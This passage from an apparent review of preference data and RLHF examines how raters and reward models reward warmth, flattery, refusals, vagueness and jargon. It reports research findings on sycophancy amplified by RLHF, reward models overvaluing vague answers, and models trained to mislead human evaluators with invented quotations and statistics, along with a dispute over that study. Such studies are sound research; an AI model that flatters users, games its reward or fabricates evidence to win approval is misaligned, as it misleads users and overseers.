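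This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the errors in small models. It is less convincing for larger ones, because Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training did little or no harm to models of 32 billion parameters or more. The comparison also left out sad users, for whom the difference between warm and original models had been largest.

Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that training on warm responses can make models less honest under pressure. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. Warm versions of these examples left most scores nearly unchanged but lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, for example by using a firm tone to correct mistakes and a warm one only for emotional support, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the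 third gained 20.

They also used reinforcement learning to make one model more empathetic, with another AI model supplying most of the reward. The trained model's score for replies to counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for trivia and honesty each fell by about 6 points. This was a single training run, so the result is preliminary.

Warmth training may have other side effects, depending on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that it can make models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to train models on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming things down. Such examples could teach a model that it can be kind without giving in.

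### When warmth helps the user

Comfort can benefit a reader, even when it comes from a chatbot. The frightened 28-year-old may sleep better after a kind reply, and may take in the advice about tests more easily. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which empathetic communication improved patients' health as well as their experience of care. A sympathetic sentence also does the reader very little harm if the rest of the answer is sound.

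Warmth can make users like an answer more, and rate it higher, without making them calmer, better informed or more likely to do something useful. "I'd be happy to help" before a list of flights is a harmless example. Such warmth becomes harmful if it makes people less critical. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who used a warm chatbot to look up information agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used a less warm one. Warmth didn't change how often they checked the answers. Only seven participants mentioned it in their comments, and raters who don't notice its effect can't report it.

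A study could separate these cases by giving people with a real question one of three versions of the same answer. One version would open with a sympathetic sentence, another with a neutral sentence of the same length, and the third would go straight to the answer. Half the answers would contain a serious mistake. Participants would rate the answer and say how sincere it seemed. The researchers would measure how worried participants were, what they remembered, whether they noticed any mistake and, a week later, what they had done.

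If the sympathetic version got better ratings than the neutral one and also left people calmer or more likely to book the right test, the raters would have rewarded something useful. If only the ratings improved, they would have rewarded mere expressions of sympathy. And if people who read the sympathetic version missed more mistakes, training the chatbot on their ratings would teach it to make its errors harder to notice.

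## Differences between raters and between datasets

A chatbot's "I'm sorry" can seem kind to one rater and patronising to another. Similarly, a joke or a formal tone can make raters more likely to prefer an answer in one preference dataset and less likely to in another. Developers often train one model on several datasets, so they may be training it on contradictory preferences.

### Finding preferences without a list of guesses

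Most studies of preference data start from a list of qualities to look for, such as Sharma and colleagues' 23 features. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied a method that needs no list to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets included Arena votes, PRISM, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness), upvotes on Reddit comments, and Community Alignment, in which raters compared answers that one model had written to reflect different values.

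The method works as follows:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, which leaves a representation of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. The researchers allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair.
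3. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two sets of results agree better than chance.
4. A regression estimates how each feature affects the choice between answers of equal length:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

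Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are the regression's fitted parameters. The researchers report the effect as A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, an effect of −14 points means that answers with more of the feature won about 43% of the time.

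A reward model with the full text did better than guessing, and the features captured 67% of that improvement on average. The share was 93% for Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

### The same manner in different places

The table shows some of the features that concern an answer's manner.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering directly | −14 |
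| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers penalised deflection, but answers that went along with violent or illegal requests also lost 14 points. Both results make sense if the workers wanted the model to refuse harmful requests and answer everything else directly. PRISM participants seem to have wanted a chatbot to discuss abortion or religion without taking a side. They may have found a refusal to comment evasive and a firm opinion presumptuous, but the data contain only their choices, not their reasons.

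Each dataset had its own features, so to compare them more fairly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini apply the same feature descriptions to 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was strongly preferred on Arena, but in PRISM it lowered the win rate more than any other feature in the comparison. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment.

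Part of the difference may be that Reddit users were voting on comments by other people, and they might not enjoy the same joke from a chatbot. This can't be the whole explanation, because Arena users were voting on chatbots and also liked jokes. The prompts also differed, since PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects, where a joke is more likely to seem callous. Researchers would have to show Arena users and PRISM participants the same pairs of responses to find out whether the raters themselves differ.

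A feature's description can also leave out what mattered to raters. In PRISM, a neutral tone that avoided partisan language raised the win rate by 9 points, while a "neutral, informational tone" that avoided personal opinions lowered it by 8, though the two descriptions sound nearly the same. The researchers recommend treating each description as a starting point and reading the answers it describes.

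Movva and colleagues also warn that the effects are correlations, and that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left-wing or centrist. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. For example, one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and was told that sustainability "should be at the forefront of fashion choices".

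That answer also promotes an opinion nobody asked for, which was part of Google's definition of preachiness. Raters may have disliked it because it sounded preachy or just because they wanted advice on what to wear. Either way, a reward model could learn to penalise answers that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

The datasets also differ in which preferences they can reveal, since raters can only choose between the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model and differed more in content, such as whether they suggested luxury or budget travel.

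### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues also tested whether changing the votes on a single feature, refusal, would change a reward model. In the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the edited data.

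Reversing 1,000 of the votes raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's performance on other sections, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change. Reversing the votes also changed Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

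This is strong evidence that a fairly small group of votes can determine what a reward model learns about refusals, although the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the model. Reversing a vote also assumes that the user was wrong. One of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature came from a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Reversing that vote rewards a chatbot for saying it doesn't "feel comfortable" with a tasteless story, a reply many users would find preachy.

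### Why raters disagree about the same pair

Raters often disagree even within one dataset. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. After leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, it found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

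The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting to 20% and 32% respectively, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%. Most disagreement therefore seems to come from taste or an unclear prompt rather than annotators' mistakes.

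Some of the ten causes could involve a perceived attitude, though none is itself one. In 10% of each sample, annotators disagreed about how complex an answer should be. An answer that explains Schrödinger's cat from scratch may seem considerate to a beginner and condescending to a physicist. In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, both answers were refusals. In one example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer opened with "It is important to recognize", and in the other the model apologised and said it had to correct the user's assumption. An annotator could find either answer preachy, or approve of the correction.

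An AI judge doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements fairly. When MultiPref's annotators disagreed about two refusals and only one contained judgemental language, the AI judge preferred the judgemental one 65% of the time and the other one 25% of the time. It also tended to reject refusals that plainly said the model couldn't comply. Judgemental refusals may contain more explanation, so the judge might have been rewarding the explanation despite the tone.

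A rater's beliefs can affect whether they find a text hostile. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while people who considered hate speech more harmful rated them as more racist (0.53).

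These correlations are large partly because the questions overlap. The scale measures whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with the post will naturally score high on the scale and not call the post racist.

The posts in African American English are more relevant to tone, because their content was harmless. More conservative people and those with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (correlations below 0.1). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained vulgar language or slurs. Here, conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist.

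People wrote all these posts, so Sap and colleagues' results may not carry over to chatbots. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) looked at ratings of chatbot answers and found that toxic wording lowered scores more among younger raters. It also found weaker evidence that younger raters rewarded compassion more, but the uncertainty range just included zero, so there may be no age difference in how raters respond to compassion.

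### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters may not reflect a difference in preferences. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research and see the same problem in many ratings of AI answers, including the inconsistent ones in PRISM.

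They also analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Because the inconsistency went with more lenient ratings, averaging more raters of the same kind wouldn't cancel it out, as it mostly should with random noise.

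However, the rating scale could produce some of this pattern. Someone who gives every alarming prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by more than 10 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary much more. Removing inconsistent raters would then remove the more moderate ones, whether or not their opinions were real. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show that the new verdicts are better, and they leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model. The raters also scored prompts, not answers or their tone.

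The format of the task can also change people's choices. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students scored each answer in 720 pairs from Anthropic's data separately and, at another time, chose between the two answers in a pair. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct choices matched each other (59%). The preference was completely reversed in 12% of comparisons for the same student and 19% for two different students. In the remaining mismatches, one judgement was a tie.

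Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided students in one of the two formats also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the answers. Disagreement about a pair is therefore weak evidence that its tone is inherently ambiguous.

### What raters write about their reasons

Raters' stated reasons should help show what attitude they perceived. Movva and colleagues checked their features against written explanations from Community Alignment. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% mentioned something related to at least one of the four features active in that response pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This supports the method, but an AI model judged the matches and ignored direction, so an explanation praising an answer's lists would count as a match for a feature that represents a lack of lists.

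The researchers print 11 of the explanations, which cover things like route planning, list format and a restaurant's local ingredients. None attributes a motive to the chatbot. The closest is a complaint that one answer about language requirements was "too strict".

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a larger analysis, based on a keyword search of annotators' justifications. Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of justifications, words related to coherence in 49.5% and words related to length in 31.2%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) sorted justifications in a similar way, using the same five preset qualities. These don't include attitude, so a comment like "this one talks down to the user" could go uncounted. HelpSteer3's guidelines also limited justifications to one or two sentences, which would encourage annotators to mention a factual error and leave out a slight annoyance.

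PRISM participants also commented in their own words, so researchers could search both their comments and the HelpSteer justifications for words like "patronising", "preachy" and "sincere". This would give only a minimum for how often raters perceive an attitude, because people are often poor at explaining their own choices. Someone put off by an answer's tone may sincerely say that it was too long.

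No study seems to record both the motive a rater attributes to each of two chatbot answers and which answer the rater prefers. Yu and Rau asked people whether an assistant was siding with them just to please them, but they asked about single answers, not pairs. The gap is serious because, without both records, researchers have to guess how a cue in an answer leads to the rater's choice.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) has the closest design. In it, 100 university students compared AI answers with real ones from online platforms, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they chose the answer that looked more like a real user's work and the one they would prefer to like or endorse. Replacing the first question with "Which answer talks down to the reader?" would fill much of the gap. But the students saw both questions on the same page, and someone who has just called an answer condescending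 may feel obliged to choose the other one. Half the raters could therefore give their preference before seeing the question about attitude.

### When one rater hears care and another hears condescension

Suppose that an answer to a worried patient opens with "It's completely understandable that you're anxious." Of the raters, 60% hear care and choose this answer over a plain one 80% of the time. The other 40% hear condescension and choose it 20% of the time. Overall, it wins

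0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24, just as if every rater had slightly preferred the sympathetic answer. The chatbot then learns to favour a sentence that 40% of people find condescending.

Many developers first combine several raters' choices into one majority vote. With five raters drawn at random for each pair, the sympathetic answer would win about 61% of these majority votes, and the reward gap would grow to about 0.45. If raters were evenly split between the two impressions, the gap would be zero, and the reward model would learn that the sentence makes no difference, even though most raters react strongly to it.

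Researchers can check for such hidden splits when a dataset identifies its raters. For the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters. Most raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Raters also preferred practical answers to ones that turned the question into an ethical or social critique, and they differed mostly in how strong that preference was. The average effect was 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so if the effects follow a normal distribution, only about 4% of raters would favour the critique.

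An answer's focus on emotions and empathy had almost no effect on average (−0.02), and the effect varied very little between raters (a standard deviation of 0.08). This is evidence that raters in this dataset don't split into one camp that likes such answers and another that dislikes them. However, the measure may mostly reflect an answer's topic rather than its sympathy towards the user. The same rater might also hear care in one answer and condescension in the next, which wouldn't show up as a difference between raters.

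Reward models can also learn to detect disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained some to predict both an average reward and a variance for each answer, with a high variance for answers that some raters love and others hate. On MultiPref, these models predicted preferences as well as ordinary reward models did. They were also better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for ordinary models and 0.5 for guessing. The improvement is modest, but it could help developers find answers to examine more closely.

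How developers should respond to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalising the model when people want different things, and improving the question when people have understood it differently. The raters of the answer to the worried patient may all want the chatbot to be kind and disagree only about whether this sentence is kind. If so, finding wording that both groups hear as kind would be better than giving plainer answers to those who heard condescension.

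Some evidence suggests that wording can appeal across such a divide. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies to people who had described a conflict and compared them with versions rewritten to engage more openly with those people. Participants preferred the rewritten versions, even when they did not sympathise with the person asking. The preference was at least four times as strong when the original reply was written by a person as when it came from an AI model.

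## Whether reward models and training amplify the display of attitude

In the example of the worried patient, raters chose the sympathetic answer in 56% of comparisons. Training on those choices could lead a chatbot to write that kind of answer more than 90% of the time. Part of the increase can come from the reward model, which may give sympathy more weight than the raters did. The rest can come from the training that follows, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

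### How a slight preference becomes a habit

During RLHF, high rewards pull the chatbot towards some answers, while a penalty holds it close to the starting model. The best possible trade-off between the two gives each answer a new probability:

P_new = P_start × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the rewards come from people's preferences or from a program that checks answers.

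In the earlier example with invented numbers, answer A was solid but cold and had a reward of 1.2, while answer B was thinner but warmer and had a reward of 1.8. If the starting model gives both equally often, the odds of B over A after training are exp(0.6 / β).

| β | Odds of B against A | How often the chatbot gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

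At β = 1, the chatbot gives B exactly as often as raters preferred it, and with a weaker penalty it gives B more often. Raters chose A in about a third of comparisons, but at β = 0.1 the chatbot gives A about once in 400 answers. At the same β, the sympathetic answer to the worried patient, with its reward gap of 0.24, would rise to 92% of answers, although 40% of raters found it condescending.

This calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, both equally likely at the start, that the reward model captures the raters' preferences exactly, and that training finds the best trade-off, which real training algorithms only approximate. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the starting model gave B only 1% of the time, training would raise this to 1.8% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 0.1.

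Only the ratio of r to β affects the result, so a reward model that doubles every gap between answers has the same effect as halving β. Methods that train in rounds, using the latest model as the new starting point each time, can have a similar effect. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds are in theory equivalent to a single round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would then also bring B to 99.8%. In the paper's experiments, however, models trained in rounds did significantly better on the true goal than models trained once with a low β, so the theory is incomplete.

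### Rare answers with very high rewards

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when training makes a chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often. Under a strong penalty, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase it.

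Suppose a starting model is equally likely to flatter someone about a business plan or to be candid. Every candid answer gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten flattering answers get 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 2. Flattering answers therefore average only 0.2, and light training (β = 1) reduces flattery from 50% to 38%. But heavier training (β = 0.25) raises it from 50% to 85%, and nearly all of those flattering answers are the charming kind. A developer who tested the chatbot after light training could conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery, then get the opposite result from heavier training.

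Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards for actual answers. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

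They then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from a chatbot. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that picking the best of up to 32 replies made repeated mistakes less common, since the rewards favoured correction on most prompts in this study too. However, a chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

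The researchers suggest the bias may be stronger when raters write their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They didn't test this, but it matters because Anthropic's crowdworkers, PRISM participants and Arena users all rated answers to their own prompts. A simple test would be to give the same pairs of answers to raters who didn't write the prompts.

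### Where reward models go further than people

The calculations so far assume that the reward model reflects raters' preferences accurately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

They built counterfactual pairs for each feature by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrite the result to have less of it. Because both answers in a pair were rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three AI judges then compared the same pairs.

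The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. People preferred the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models in 47.5%. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models in 60.1%. The reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

An answer can display an attitude through jargon or vagueness. One rewritten answer replaced the point that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which sounds expert but tells most readers less. The vague answers sounded thorough because they touched on many aspects of a subject, but they explained none of them.

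The result for vagueness does not necessarily contradict the low scores that reward models gave partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' study. Those answers held back details on sensitive topics, while the vague answers here covered technical questions about language research. Also, three of the researchers made the human judgments on vagueness, and they knew what they were testing.

The pattern was different for flattery. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and AI judges about 75–85% of the time. The study therefore shows AI judges, but not reward models, exaggerating people's taste for flattery.

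To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data.

Another explanation for jargon is that annotators may have chosen those answers for their content, since technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is no higher than the 54.4% in the training data, though the comparison is rough because the two rates come from different kinds of pairs. The models may not have learned to tell useful expertise from needless jargon, which people did easily when the two answers differed in little else.

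Expressions of doubt are a clearer case of amplification. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, raters were only slightly biased against them, but the reward model trained on the same datasets scored them very low.

### Cues inside a reward model

Researchers can also look for cues in a reward model's internal activity. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a sum that people can inspect:

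r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z measures how strongly a feature is present in the answer, and each w is the weight the reward model gives it. A sparse autoencoder, the type of network Movva and colleagues used on preference data, finds the features. Only a small fraction of them are active for any one answer. GPT-4o writes a description of each feature based on passages that activate it.

One feature, which GPT-4o described as guidance, support and information, has a positive weight. The passages that activate it include "Let's talk about it when you have some time. Take care!" and an offer to chat about other topics. Another feature, described as derogatory and offensive, has a negative weight. This reward model therefore appears to give higher scores to encouragement and lower scores to contempt.

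The descriptions are only approximate, though. The passages for the supportive feature also include a remark about how well-crafted stories engage readers. Those for the derogatory feature include advice on using aliases to avoid attention, which is suspicious but not rude, so that feature's negative weight could come mostly from penalising illegal advice.

A third feature, labelled "ethical considerations", has about twice the weight of the supportive one. Its passages include sound advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, and the line "how about we discuss ways to promote equality and respect for everyone?" Many users would find the second preachy if they had asked for a joke. The reward model may thus reward a useful warning and a moralising change of subject through the same feature. A feature's effect also depends on how active it is, so the weights alone don't show which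 feature changes scores the most.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes similar experiments on an older reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data. Adding "You're right. I'm wrong." to exchanges about simple facts raised the reward considerably, as did "Thank you. No problem!" A feature for "I don't know" lowered the reward. In one case, a crowdworker had chosen a reply whose score rose from 4.79 to 6.02 when this feature was removed.

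One commenter counted the pairs in the training data in which only one reply contained the phrase "I don't know". That reply was preferred in 165 pairs and rejected in 230, or 58% of the time. If the two replies had differed in nothing else, this would justify a reward gap of about 0.33, much less than the drop of 1.2 in the example. But the example comes from a search for the features with the largest effects, so the phrase may matter less elsewhere.

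This reward model was also small and inaccurate. It even penalised web addresses, and the post's author would be very surprised if ChatGPT's reward model had the same problems. The custom test sentences were unlike anything a trained chatbot would normally write, so the model may have scored ordinary answers more accurately. Still, the tests changed the features directly, so they show what affected the score, which correlations in preference data cannot do.

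### Better answers or more convincing ones

A chatbot can exploit a reward model by writing answers that score well but that people would reject, such as absurdly long ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The 35 story evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the 10 program evaluators were students with programming experience.

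The researchers tried two reward models for the stories, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked programs. The table compares the models before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
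|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first setting, evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly more time on the programs after RLHF than before, so they hadn't become careless.

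Very little of this seems to come from a displayed attitude. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and made subtler errors of reasoning. They also kept to one line of argument, whereas before training a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. One evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", which was a reasonable response, but the evidence was fabricated. The programs had no tone, and misled evaluators because they passed simple tests and were hard to read.

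Evaluators could learn to ignore a confident tone, but to catch a fake quotation they have to look it up, which takes time. Removing all assertiveness from these models' arguments would probably leave most of the problem in place.

### A dispute about the stories

The models in the experiment may have bluffed because they lacked the information to answer correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

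Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, but gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer chatbot that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose significantly along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy dropped, but it was still no worse after training than before, so the newer chatbot or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the other two settings or the tests with human evaluators.

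The original researchers replied that many training systems cut off long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper described neither choice.

The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is still informative about what can happen when the source of the reward can't check an answer. A rater who judges an unfamiliar subject by tone can't check the answer either. In support of this, Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

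### AI judges and their reactions to tone

Current training draws reward from human preferences, AI feedback and automatic checks of correctness. Developers rarely publish how much each source contributes, so outsiders can't tell how much of a chatbot's tone comes from human raters.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or AI models could avoid annotators' biases. But AI judges can have biases of their own. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, they chose flattering answers more often than people did.

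AI judges also favour confident wording, even in long technical documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one. They told it to keep the scientific content, length and structure the same. Six AI models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed one version at a time. The confident style had a strong and consistent effect in the paper's favour across these models. Making the English sound more or less like a native speaker's had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

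The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. The reviewers may therefore have been penalising unusually heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence, much as Arena users seemed to dislike doubt more than they liked certainty. The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automatic check that the facts had stayed the same (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones). Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious score to 0.935, so most of the difference came from the wording. A small change in content could still explain part of the reviewers' reaction.

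AI judges differ in how much they value tone. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and empathy. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed. For instance, they could agree that one workout plan was more specific and the other more insightful, but choose different plans.

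The researchers estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, weighted empathy above correctness, and the newer Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness. These weights summarize a judge's choices statistically and don't show how it makes them. If a developer used Gemma-3-27B to supply rewards, a kind answer with a mistake could often score higher than a correct but colder one.

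Seven people who judged 21 of the disputed cases showed the same pattern, agreeing 92.8% of the time on the separate attributes but only 57.6% on which answer was better. The researchers selected these cases by hand, and annotators agree much less about condescension than the 92.8% figure would suggest. Even so, some disagreements between raters may be about how much an attitude matters, not whether it is there.

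### Teaching a reward model with counterexamples

Counterfactual pairs can correct a reward model as well as test it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that annotators had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. This took 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature, about the number of reversed Arena votes that changed how a reward model scored refusals.

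On average, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people chose the answer with more of the feature fell by 10.6 percentage points, to about 10. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in conflicts with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −17.0 |
| Length | −3.4 |
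| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Only the changes for vagueness and jargon were statistically significant. For sycophancy, the reward models already chose the agreeable answer less often than people did, and the new examples widened that gap. This counts as a failure under the study's measure, which treats the human majority as correct, but a developer who wants a candid chatbot might welcome it.

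Counterexamples can also overcorrect a reward model. In every new pair, the answer with added jargon was worse, so the reward model could learn to penalise technical terms that a specialist needs. Adding pairs in which the technical answer is better would reduce this risk. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so they didn't show how much its writing would change.

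### Separate scores and written rubrics

A developer could also score substance and attitude separately and choose the weight of each. In the example with answers A and B, raters gave attitude a weight of 0.4. Reducing this to 0.2 would make the answers tie. At 0.1, A would score 1.2 and B 0.9. Training would then amplify the preference for A, the solid answer, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot would give it 95% of the time.

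Zhang and colleagues' reward model allows this kind of adjustment after training. When they increased the weight of a safety-related feature, rewards for safe answers to risky prompts rose and other rewards barely changed. A developer could try lowering the weight of an encouragement feature, but if that feature covers both kind words and useful guidance, the change would reduce the reward for both.

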